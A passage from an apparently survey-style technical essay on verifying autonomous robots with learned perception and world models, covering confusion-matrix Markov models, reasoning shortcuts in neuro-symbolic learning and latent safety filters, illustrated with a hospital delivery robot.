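*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach and uses a fixed library of predicates. Engineers define the predicates in advance as thresholds on signals such as positions, and the model may only select from them, which keeps every formula within a grammar that software can check. The robot completed 80% of 49 constrained tasks without breaking a constraint. An auditor can read these predicates, but the positions they refer to still come from the robot's perception system.

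*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) reports a more optimistic result. Its planner keeps a set of likely states and looks for a plan that works from all of them. After finitely many steps, such a plan also works from the true state, so the vision-language model "need not be perfect". The theorem assumes that, for every observation and every fact, the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, by at least a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.1, the right answer must get at least 0.55 every time. Rounding such a model's probabilities at 0.5 would give a classifier that makes no errors. The model can be uncertain, but if it mistakes even one patient under a blanket for bedding, the assumption fails.

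### Putting the error rate into the world model

Engineers can measure how often an imperfect classifier errs and include those errors in the world model. The measurement is a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the classifier gave each answer for each true state. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to use this table to calculate the probability that a car obeys a temporal-logic rule, using the example of a pedestrian on the pavement.

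In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line. Its heading estimates on 11,108 test images were as follows:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
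|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities. When the plane points straight ahead, the network gets this right with probability 4,748/7,035, or 0.675, and reports "left" with probability 0.304. Păsăreanu and colleagues then replaced the camera and network in the model with a random draw that uses these probabilities. This makes the model a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state are known and depend only on the current state. A program called a model checker can compute the chance that the chain ever reaches a forbidden state.

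The first two steps can be worked out by hand. The plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight. The network correctly places it on the line with probability 0.842 and wrongly reports that it points left with probability 0.304. If both happen, the controller steers right. Rarer combinations bring the total chance of an unwanted right turn to about 0.27. Once the plane is to the right of the line and pointing right, there is a chance of about 0.037 that another network error makes the controller turn further right, which is a failure in the model. Multiplying the two chances gives a roughly 1% chance that the plane fails in this way within two steps.

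The method scales well because it depends on the number of answers the network can give, not on the network's size. Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time check that rejects images on which the network is likely to err. About 82% of the images passed. Among those, accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76%. The computed risk of failure also fell.

Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, used confusion matrices to design the controller itself. Their example is close to the hospital robot: a mobile robot moves between waypoints while a network predicts whether it is on course to collide with another moving agent. They split 49,000 test cases by whether the network's confidence reached 0.8. When it did, the network recognised 93% of collision courses and raised a false alarm in 5% of safe situations.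 In the remaining cases, it recognised 89% of collision courses and raised a false alarm in half of safe situations. Their software then searches for rules about when the robot should wait that give it at least a 0.9 probability of finishing without a collision. The resulting controller can act on confident predictions and be more careful with the rest.

The measured rates are uncertain. If a detector finds the person in 90 of 100 test images, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 82% and 95%. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, gave the model checker such intervals and widened them because detection also changes with distance. They tested this on a simulated car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs. Models with the widened intervals always gave a range that contained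 the true probability of safety, and models built from the measured rates alone never did. The ranges can be quite broad, which makes the guarantee less informative.

### What the error rate assumes

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images the network receives in use come from the same fixed distribution as the test images, and that the test images are independent samples from it. The Markov chain adds a third assumption, that the error is drawn anew at each step and depends only on the current state.

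This last assumption is doubtful for the hospital. Suppose the classifier misses a nearby person in 10% of frames, and the robot takes five frames on its way past. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing someone in all five is 1 in 100,000. But if the misses come from the one patient in ten who is hidden by a blanket, the classifier misses that patient in all five frames, and the chance is 1 in 10. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases. Engineers could extend the model so that a miss makes the next miss more likely, but they would need data on how misses cluster.

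Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that accuracy on heading was 91.25% in bright images and 53.87% in dark ones. For a plane that probably starts on the centre line and pointing straight, they computed a worst-case failure probability over 40 steps of 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 0.307, which is about ten times the bright-light figure and just over half the dark one. A hospital that tested its robot on a mixture of day and night images could misjudge the risk in the same way.

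Watson and colleagues therefore use a separate matrix for each condition. If the chance of failure in any one period is at most p under every condition, then the chance of failure over k periods, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − p)^k, provided each period leaves the plane in a suitable state for the next. An expert still has to list the conditions in advance, and may think of bright and dark but miss a less obvious one, such as a ward that has just switched to patterned blankets.

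For conditions outside the list, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee that weakens when the surroundings change. The method uses data collected in the new environment to compute the probability that the old model still covers it. The resulting guarantee has two parts, for example 95% confidence that the model covers the new ward and, if it does, at most a 1% chance of a violation. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) sets thresholds for detecting such a change during operation, then updates both the network and the controller. Both are good responses to distribution shift, where a part is used in different conditions from those it was tested in. However, the method of Peper and colleagues needs the true state alongside the network's estimate for every new sample.

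On a taxiway, the true state is a distance and an angle that a surveyor could measure. For *near*, the rows of the confusion matrix come from annotators' labels. If the annotators did not mark patients completely covered by a blanket as persons, a classifier that ignores such patients is scored as correct, and the model checker receives an error rate of zero for them. Because the matrix measures only how often the network departs from the annotators' judgment, it cannot show whether they applied "person" as the hospital meant it, and more data labeled the same way would not help.

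### Stating the rule in metres

Sanjit Seshia, Tommaso Dreossi and colleagues, who work on verifying systems with learned components, argue that a safety specification doesn't need a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody can write. In their view, the specification should apply to the whole car rather than to its classifier, and it can use physical quantities, such as a minimum distance the car must always keep from other objects. A perception error then matters only if it leads the car to break that rule. For example, mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian may be harmless, but failing to detect either at close range is not.

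*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019), which Seshia wrote with three colleagues, applies this to keeping a car in its lane. A simulator searches for situations in which the whole system breaks its safety rule. Software uses these failures to build a simple model of how perception goes wrong, designs a new controller against that model, and repeats the search.

The reply works well for taxiing. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it, and neither rule contains a learned concept. Cleaveland and colleagues likewise required their car to stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle, which anyone can check afterwards without consulting the network. But the car only braked when the network detected something, and it crashed in two runs out of three. The car still depends on the classifier, though the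 rule makes the classifier's errors easier to recognise as failures.

The hospital's rule is only partly physical. It specifies a distance of two metres and a speed of 0.5 m/s, but the distance is to a person, and physics does not determine which objects are persons. The engineers could drop the word "person" and require the robot to be slow within two metres of anything. In a corridor less than four metres wide, the robot is always within two metres of a wall, so it would have to move slowly the whole way. They could exempt walls, and then doors, radiators and beds. But a bed may have a patient in it, so exempting beds would again raise the question of what counts as a person.

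A better version exempts only fixed structures on a surveyed map. If the laser scanner detects anything else, including a trolley, a bin or a patient under blankets, the robot would treat it as a person. This is a sound over-approximation of the concept of a person, provided the map is right and the scanner detects everything that matters. It removes the classifier from the safety argument, but the robot slows down for a lot of furniture. The remaining assumptions are about geometry, such as whether the laser beam passes above a patient lying on the floor, and engineers know how to test those. This approach is probably worthwhile for a robot that carries medicines, because the delays are tolerable and they prevent harm that would be unacceptable.

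The same move is harder when the concept has no convenient physical superset. Dalrymple's sample specification depends on the predicate *Injured*. Engineers could replace it with a limit on contact force, but a push that a nurse would hardly notice may break a frail patient's hip. They could set the limit for the frailest patient on the ward, but a doctor would then have to say how much force that patient can bear. The limit would also miss injuries the robot causes without contact, such as when a patient falls while stepping out of its way.

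## Why satisfying the rules does not fix what a learned concept means

Training the classifier behind *near* takes thousands of images in which someone has marked every person. Engineers can avoid this labeling by training a network through a rule. They supply images with the correct decision for each, such as "stop", and training adjusts the network until its concepts lead to that decision under the rule. Decisions are often easy to collect, since a car's logs already record when the driver stopped.

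This approach belongs to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic. A network called the concept extractor turns an image into concepts, such as "pedestrian: yes, red light: no", and a reasoning step applies the fixed rule to them. Training corrects the system when its decision is wrong, but nobody checks the concepts. Even a correct and complete rule, with enough data, does not force each concept to take on its intended meaning. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A reasoning shortcut, as they define it, occurs when such a system predicts accurately and complies with the rules but attaches the wrong meanings to the concepts.

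### Sixty ways to label four digits

In a common test, the network receives two images of handwritten digits and labels each one separately with a digit from 0 to 9. The only feedback is the correct sum of the two digits. Suppose the training data contains just two examples: images of "4" and "5", which sum to 9, and images of "3" and "2", which sum to 5.

The first pair could be 0 and 9, 1 and 8, and so on up to 9 and 0, which makes ten possibilities. The second could be anything from 0 and 5 to 5 and 0, which makes six. The two choices are independent, so 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit the data perfectly, and only one is intended. In one of the other 59, the network labels the "4" as 3, the "5" as 6, the "3" as 1 and the "2" as 4.

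Adding different sums to the data would help, but adding more pictures of the same two sums would not. If the data also includes "5" + "5" = 10, the image "5" has to mean 5, so "4" has to mean 4. Adding "5" + "3" = 8 then forces "3" to mean 3 and "2" to mean 2. Asking for the product of each original pair as well as the sum would still leave four possible assignments, because exchanging the meanings of "4" and "5", or of "3" and "2", changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues incorrectly say that only the intended assignment would remain.

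### Exchanging pedestrians and red lights

For some rules, no amount of data about correct decisions can determine what the learned concepts mean. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian would still stop the car exactly when it should. Nobody could detect the swap from the car's decisions, even if the data covered every combination of pedestrians and red lights.

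Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" is only one possible error. Three situations call for stopping: a pedestrian alone, a red light alone, or both. The network can label each one as any of the three without changing the decision, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments, 26 of them wrong. If it labels all three as a red light alone, it never outputs "pedestrian".

The confusion is harmless if the car only ever has to follow this one rule. Marconato and colleagues show what happens when someone reuses the concepts in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. When a person steps into the road, the network outputs "red light, no pedestrian", so the ambulance drives on.

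The same could happen to the hospital robot. Suppose engineers trained *near* and *wet* together from driving logs, using the rule "be slow if a person is near or the floor is wet". The network might swap the two concepts and still match the logs. Later the hospital fits tyres with better grip and drops the part about wet floors, which leaves G (*near* → *slow*). The robot now slows for puddles and passes people at full speed. A verifier would still prove the formula, because the robot is slow whenever its software evaluates *near* as true. Marconato and colleagues warn of the same problem in verification tools that take a concept's definition from a trained network.

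### Shortcuts as symmetries of the rules

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the problem as a search for all the ways to assign meanings to the network's outputs that satisfy the rules. If there is only one, the system has no shortcuts. They trace any other assignments to symmetries, which are changes of meaning that leave every rule satisfied. Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" is a symmetry of the stopping rule because "A or B" is equivalent to "B or A".

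In their introductory example, four kinds of image must receive the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The labels of the first and fourth images must sum to 3, and so must those of the second and third. Eight assignments satisfy both rules. If a person labels the second image 1, the third must be 2, and only two assignments remain. If the person also labels the first image, only one remains.

One way to test for shortcuts is to swap two labels throughout a valid assignment and check whether the rules still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that every shortcut-free set of rules passes this test, at least where each label belongs to exactly one output. But a set of rules can pass and still allow shortcuts. For example, three images could have the labels 0, 1 and 2, under the rule that each label is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping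 any two labels breaks the rule, but shifting every label by one step gives 1, 2, 0, which is also valid.

They also worked out how many human labels it takes to find the intended assignment. With r possible labels and k shortcuts, no strategy can guarantee success with fewer than log_r(k + 1) labels, and in the worst case a person has to label every output whose meaning is in doubt. The example with four images has seven shortcuts, and log₄ 8 is 1.5, so at least two labels are needed, and two are enough.

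Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so some cases probably can't be decided quickly. In practice, a solver took about half a second or less on each of eight tasks from rsbench, a benchmark suite for studying shortcuts. When each label had to be used exactly once, two tasks involving digits had no shortcuts. The two driving tasks had at least 10,000, the number at which the search stopped. Takemura and colleagues used only a few synthetic examples for the driving tasks, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

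The researchers then tried to repair the tasks by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. The digit tasks needed one or two fixes. One of the driving tasks needed 21, one for each of its outputs, so a person would in effect have specified what every output meant. Safety rules seem likely to have the same problem, because they tend to list several reasons for the same cautious action.

### How often trained networks take shortcuts

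These counts show which shortcuts are available, but training might still find the intended meanings by chance. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications. However, networks readily learn them on benchmarks.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained several systems on four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the meanings of 0 and 1. The other two allow shortcuts, and every shortcut gets 2, 3 and 4 all wrong, because a wrong value for 2 forces wrong values for 3 and 4. With 10,000 training examples, the best system labelled an average of 41.1% of test digits correctly over ten runs. About 41% of the test images are 0s and 1s, so a network that got only those right would score about the same. The best system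 therefore appears to have learned a shortcut in all ten runs.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured the problem on three rsbench tasks. DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, had an average F1 score across concepts of 0.04 on a restricted digit-sum task, 0.25 on patterns of coloured shapes and 0.08 on real dashcam images. Shortcuts may not fully explain the low dashcam score, because recognising 21 concepts in street scenes is hard anyway. But the network also merged most of the concepts, scoring 0.82 for concept collapse on a scale from 0 to 1.

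### Remedies and their cost in human judgment

Labelling the concepts themselves solves the problem, but it brings back the work that training through rules was meant to avoid. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts. Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared it with methods that need less labelling on the digit-sum task. These included a reconstruction penalty, which discourages the system from merging two digits by requiring it to redraw the image from its concepts, and an entropy term, which rewards the network for using all the concepts evenly. The table gives the F1 for concepts in DeepProbLog and two other common systems, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks.

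| Remedy | What people label | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sums only | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | Sums only | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | Sums only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Some concept labels | Every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Some concept labels, with entropy | Every 4 and 9 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Prototypes | One image of each digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

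Andolfi and Giunchiglia propose prototypes as a remedy, and these clearly performed best relative to the amount of labelling they need. A concept's prototype is the average embedding of its labelled examples. The network gives the concept a higher probability when a new image is closer to that prototype. Both the rule and the distances to the prototypes affect each training update, so the network cannot easily learn a meaning that satisfies the rule but is nothing like the labelled examples.

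The examples have to cover the concepts, though. On the coloured shapes, DeepProbLog with prototypes scored 0.94 when every concept had an example, 0.65 when one had none and 0.42 when two had none. For the dashcam images, people made 2,646 yes-or-no judgments, 21 for each of 126 pictures. F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, with a spread of about 0.15, so the gain is uncertain. Collapse improved more clearly, falling from 0.82 to 0.35. The method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, which is more plausible for handwritten digits than for reasons to brake.

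Takemura and Inoue changed the training objective instead. Their method writes the rules as a matrix with a separate entry for each basic statement, so that when a rule is broken, training corrects the particular classification that broke it. They tested it on a different kind of shortcut. The training data had no labelled 6s, only the rule "if the image turned upside down is a 9, the image is a 6". A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, much as the hospital robot can satisfy its safety rule by never leaving the charging station. Semantic Loss did this in 100% of cases and recognised none of the 6s. The new method recognised 92.3% of them, though only 42.4% on a second set of digits from the US Postal Service. An older system, DeepStochLog, did better on both, with 97.7% and 56.6%.

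On the four sums described above, the new method and one version of a system called NeurASP tied for the best score, 41.1%. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the intended meanings, but the new method still scored only 68.3% and needed two more sums to reach 99.5%. Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19.1% throughout. Logically ruling out shortcuts is therefore not enough, because training may still fail to find the one remaining assignment.

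People supply judgment in these experiments too. In the test with missing 6s, every unlabelled image the rule applied to was a 6, so someone had to pick those images out. In the experiment with sums, the rules as printed specify the intended digits, such as 2 and 3 for a sum of 5, which comes close to labelling the concepts.

Another remedy tries to flag the shortcuts rather than remove them. *bears*, a 2024 method described by Marconato and colleagues, trains several concept extractors, usually five to ten, on the same rule and rewards disagreement among them. One may label a person in the road as "pedestrian" and another as "red light". Averaging their outputs gives both concepts a probability of 0.5, so the user can see that the rule has not settled their meaning. All the extractors agree about green lights, so confidence stays high there.

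A single network that gives each concept its own independent probability cannot represent this doubt. If it gave a pedestrian and a red light a probability of 0.5 each, that would imply a 25% chance that neither is present, and so a 25% chance of "go". Training penalises that, which tends to make the network confident in one of the meanings. Flagging doubtful concepts requires no concept labels, but someone then has to label those concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that using the flags to choose what people label takes fewer labels than older selection methods. They also caution that agreement among the extractors does not prove their shared meaning is right.

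### Labelled concepts can still carry extra information

In concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one part of the model learns to predict labelled concepts and another predicts the final answer from those predictions alone, so a person can inspect or correct the predicted concepts. Researchers later found that the concept scores can also carry other information, which is called leakage. For example, scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "person", but the difference between them might encode how bright the corridor is, and the second part could learn to use it. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) still describes these models as prone to leakage when labels are scarce. A formula that uses only a yes or a no for each concept leaves much less room for leakage.

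The second part of a bottleneck model is usually learned, so its rules can also be wrong. Marconato and colleagues report that such models can combine wrong concepts with wrong rules and still give the right answers. Labelling the concepts can make them accurate without correcting the learned rules. The hospital avoids this problem as long as people write the rule and training cannot change it.

### Classifiers trained directly on labels

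Reasoning shortcuts are a problem for concepts that a network learns through rules. The hospital's camera classifier learns from labelled images instead. If it classified puddles as people, it would get every labelled image of a puddle wrong, and training would correct it. This is a good reason to pay for direct labels for a safety-critical predicate, even when decisions from driving logs are free.

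Mislearned concepts are a more direct safety concern in robots that learn by trial and error. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Umili and colleagues in which an agent had to reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door while always avoiding lava, a task written in temporal logic. The order of the pickaxe and the gem did not matter, so the agent could swap the two concepts without losing any reward. The swap did no harm in that task, but it can when someone reuses the concepts in another. Umili and colleagues also counted shortcuts like this one in formulas commonly used for such tasks and found extremely high numbers.

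Large pretrained models probably fall somewhere in between. Marconato and colleagues expect that matching huge numbers of pictures to captions forces a model to separate basic concepts such as colour and shape, because the captions act as rough labels. But they also cite tests in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts, so using them as cheap annotators can introduce errors.

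Even without shortcuts, the classifier inherits the annotators' decisions, such as whether to mark a patient under a blanket. Prototypes reduce the number of such decisions but give each one more weight. If "person" has only one reference picture, much depends on whether it shows a nurse standing in a bright corridor or a patient lying on the floor.

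## Learned dynamics and parameters estimated from data

The predicate *near* determines when the hospital's rule applies. Whether the robot can obey the rule depends on the world model's dynamics, which describe how fast people move and where they go. Engineers nearly always estimate some of this from data. How much they estimate varies a lot, and so does what an auditor can check.

### What an auditor can read

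The proof for the braking robot used a hand-written model that combined ordinary mechanics with one fitted number, the cap of 1.5 m/s on walking speed. An auditor can read every equation, see what the number stands for and ask where it came from. Suppose engineers time 999 people on the ward and set the cap at the highest speed they record. If the next person comes from the same population, the chance that she walks faster than the cap is at most 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a robot that passes 200 people a day could meet someone over the cap once every five days on average. The auditor also has to trust that the 999 people resemble the ones the robot will meet, which they may not if the engineers timed people during a quiet week.

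A more ambitious approach also learns the structure, in the form of a program or causal graph that states which variables influence which. An auditor can still read this and may spot a mistake that no accuracy test would show. For example, the robot's logs might show that it drives fast when the corridor is clear and slowly when people are around. A learner could conclude that people's positions influence the robot's speed, or that the robot's speed influences where people go. Both structures can reproduce the logged pattern, but the second predicts that driving fast will clear the corridor, and a nurse could quickly reject it. She would find it harder to notice a variable that the learner left out, such as whether the fire alarm is ringing, and she could not tell by reading whether the fitted probabilities are right.

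A neural simulator gives an auditor much less to inspect. An encoder network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and another network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. In some experiments in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), the latent state had 544 numbers, none of which engineers had designated as a speed or a position. An auditor can inspect the training recordings and measure the prediction error on new ones, but has to trust that the latent state keeps the information that matters and that the predictions stay accurate outside those recordings. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a state may compress information about hazards or merge situations that differ in safety. Models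 that generate video are easier to inspect, but the paper adds that realistic pictures can conceal wrong physics.

### Covering every real transition

A sound over-approximation allows every behaviour the real system can show. For a model that moves in steps, this comes down to a condition on single steps. Let h map each real situation to the model state that represents it, and let F(z, a) be the set of next states that the model allows after action a in state z. The model is sound if, for every real situation s, every action a and every situation s′ that can follow,

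h(s′) ∈ F(h(s), a)

If every real step has a matching step in the model, every real journey has a matching path through it. A verifier that rules out collisions on every path through the model therefore rules them out on the ward, as long as no model state that counts as safe represents an unsafe situation.

F returns a set, so the model does not have to predict where a person will go. If the model caps human speed at 4 m/s and each step lasts 0.1 seconds, the set can include every position within 40 centimetres of the person's current position. The condition then holds for anyone who stays under 4 m/s, however they move.

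A trained network is not sound by default, because training makes its predictions close on average but does not ensure that they include every possible transition. Suppose half the people at a junction step one metre to the left and half step one metre to the right. The single prediction with the smallest average squared error is straight ahead, where nobody goes. A network that outputs probabilities can represent both turns, but it may give almost no probability to something rare in its training data, such as turning back. Testing cannot establish soundness, because soundness must hold for every transition and a test set contains only finitely many.

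### Measured error and the states it covers

Engineers who cannot show that a model's error is always small can still measure how large it usually is. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes agents that learn a world model and verify it as they go. He cites two earlier papers, written with Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez, as evidence that a world model's abstraction error can be measured. This error is the gap between what the compressed model predicts and what the environment does. Engineers can estimate it by recording real transitions, encoding the situation before and after each one, and comparing the model's prediction with the encoded result. If the gap is small enough, conclusions about the compressed model hold approximately for the real system.

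A measurement like this covers the states in the data. Suppose the hospital records 10,000 transitions, of which 9,990 are in the main corridor, with an error of 2 centimetres, and 10 are by the lifts, with an error of 2 metres. The average error is 2.2 centimetres, which does not show the much larger error by the lifts. Delgrange acknowledges that current estimators often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored state space, and that these assumptions fail once the agent's behaviour changes. In his example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor finds a promising shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data included none of the forklift traffic there. He wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified, and the error estimate to update as the robot collects data.

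In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) come closer to over-approximation by turning measured errors into sets. They train a network to predict the shape of the error around each latent state, then enlarge that shape until it contains the required share of errors on held-out transitions. Their planner carries these sets forward in time to form a tube around the planned path, and requires the whole tube to avoid latent states that a learned classifier counts as violations. For the tube to hold for 50 steps with 95% probability, each step can have at most a 0.1% chance of failure, which requires at least 999 calibration transitions.

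In a simulated task where two robot arms had to move a rope around an obstacle, this planner was safe in all 35 trials. Planners with the same obstacle constraint but no error sets were safe in 69% to 78% of trials. When an arm had to carry a cube without lifting it too high, the error sets raised the safety rate to 94%, from at most 31% without them. These results are good evidence that error sets help, even when a network supplies their shape.

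The theorem behind the tube assumes that errors in use are exchangeable with the calibration errors, meaning that any ordering of the combined errors is equally likely. This is a strong assumption because the planner chooses which states the robot visits. Nath and colleagues support it by varying the starts and goals in the calibration data and by keeping the tube within a region the data cover. The theorem also assumes that the sets computed along the planned path are large enough for the path the robot actually takes.

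### Latent safety filters

Some hazards are easy to recognise in a picture and very hard to write equations for, such as spilling the contents of an open bag. Nakamura and colleagues built a latent safety filter for hazards of this kind. An encoder and a dynamics network f first learn from recordings of a robot's camera images and actions. People label images that show a failure, and another network learns from these labels to give each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative for failures. Reachability analysis then computes which states can still avoid failure, using the equation

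V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(f(z, a)) }

V(z) is the worst score the robot will get from z onwards if it always takes the best available action. A negative value means failure is unavoidable.

V can identify an unsafe state before a failure happens, as the hospital robot shows. Suppose the robot is heading for a patient and is too close to stop. It hasn't hit the patient yet, so ℓ is 0.5, but every available action leads to a collision, where V is −1. V for the current state is the smaller of 0.5 and −1, so it is −1 and the state is already lost. One moment earlier, driving on leads to that lost state, but braking leads to a stop where V is 1. The best action therefore gives 1, and if ℓ is also 1 in this earlier state, V is 1 and the state is still safe. The filter checks V for the state that a proposed action would produce, so it would let the robot brake but override an attempt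 to drive on. In one simulation with toppling blocks, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle, where they could compute the right answer. Working from images, the filter separated safe from unsafe states with an F1 score of 0.984, and its backup policy kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states. A filter given the car's true position had an F1 score of 0.987 and kept the car safe from 246. They then trained a filter for a real robot arm on 1,300 recordings of the arm handling an open bag of Skittles, including 150 with spills. A deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and 3 of those 4 spills were of a single sweet.

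An exact solution to the equation would be a theorem about f and ℓ. Nakamura and colleagues say the assurance is that the robot will try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". In practice, a latent state with hundreds of numbers is too large for an exact solution, so another network learns V by trial and error inside the model. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the method currently lacks formal assurances because all of these networks can be wrong.

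The filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&Ms bag, which are stiffer and have contents of a different weight. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the M&Ms bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the dynamics network lacked a basis for predicting how they would move.

The definition of failure can also depend on learned similarity. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user define a failure at run time by supplying a picture of it. A network compares the current latent state with that of the picture, and a threshold sets how similar they must be to count as a failure. The filter kept the simulated car safe from 92.4% of starting states, against 90.8% for a filter trained for one fixed hazard. When the researchers compared the world model's latent states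 directly, without the extra network, the filter rated 48% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 8% when the network was used. Similarity between the world model's latent states evidently did not match what the users meant by similar. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the similarity score on labelled pairs of images, which gives a statistical guarantee of recognising failures. They then applied the same threshold to V, which the guarantee does not cover, and assumed that errors in V were marginal.

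The encoder can cause a more basic failure by leaving the hazard out of the latent state. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) placed a block, visible in the camera images, in a simulated maze through which a planner steered a ball. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The world model's encoder gave both scenes practically the same latent state. A filter using that state never distinguished between the scenes in a pair. It rejected the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116.

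Mootz and colleagues had calibrated this filter to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions. It accepted 1.8% overall, but 15.3% of those where the block caused the danger. The overall rate stayed within the limit because most dangers in the maze involved walls, which do not move. In a hospital, a filter could likewise meet its overall limit by handling beds and trolleys well while never detecting a patient on the floor. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels was an effective remedy. It told 86% of the pairs apart and accepted 2.9% of the dangers caused by the block. Adding the labels to the world model's own training helped much less.

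How much this loss matters depends on how different the merged situations are. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses the term "fiber defect" for the variation in true safety across states that an encoder cannot distinguish. Suppose an encoder maps two corridors to the same latent state, one with the nearest person 5 metres away and the other with the nearest person 1 metre away. Their margins from the two-metre line are 3 metres and −1 metre, a difference of 4 metres. A certificate based on the safer corridor would need a margin of at least 4 metres to cover both, but it has only 3. A better dynamics model could not fix this, because the encoder has already discarded the difference.

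### Why planners find the model's errors

Suppose a world model is right about 99% of possible routes through the hospital but wrongly predicts that the other 1% are fast and perfectly safe. A test on random routes would show 99% accuracy. A planner that compares 1,000 routes will find about ten of the bad ones and choose one of them, because they appear to be the best. Average accuracy therefore becomes a less reliable guide to the chosen route as the planner searches harder. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

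Reachability analysis has the same weakness because it also takes a maximum over actions. A state counts as safe if the model predicts an escape for even one action, so a single optimistic error is enough to make an unsafe state count as safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show this with a model of a simulated car. The model's training data contained no examples of the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When they gave the model actions that drove the car into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat driving into the region as an escape.

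Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model on a car that only went straight or turned left, and the resulting filter treated states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape. If the data lacks hazards instead, the filter is not cautious enough. People try to keep hazards such as spills out of the training data, but a model cannot predict spills unless the data includes some.

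### Leaving unknowns open

As described earlier, Ammann answers complaints about imperfect models by arguing that a model must be sound but need not be exact, so it can represent unknowns as sets of possibilities. If the model contains no guesses, the planner also cannot exploit an optimistic one, because its plan has to work for every possibility in the set.

In the hospital corridor, raising the cap on how fast people are assumed to move slows the robot. With the cap at 1.5 m/s, the robot has to react when a person is 3.625 metres away. With a cap of 4 m/s, which covers the running nurse, the distance is 5.375 metres. Suppose the corridor has a door every ten metres and the robot slows for any door within the reaction distance, ahead or behind, because someone may come out. It can then drive at full speed for 2.75 metres out of every ten under the lower cap, but under the higher one it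 is always too close to a door and never exceeds 0.5 m/s.

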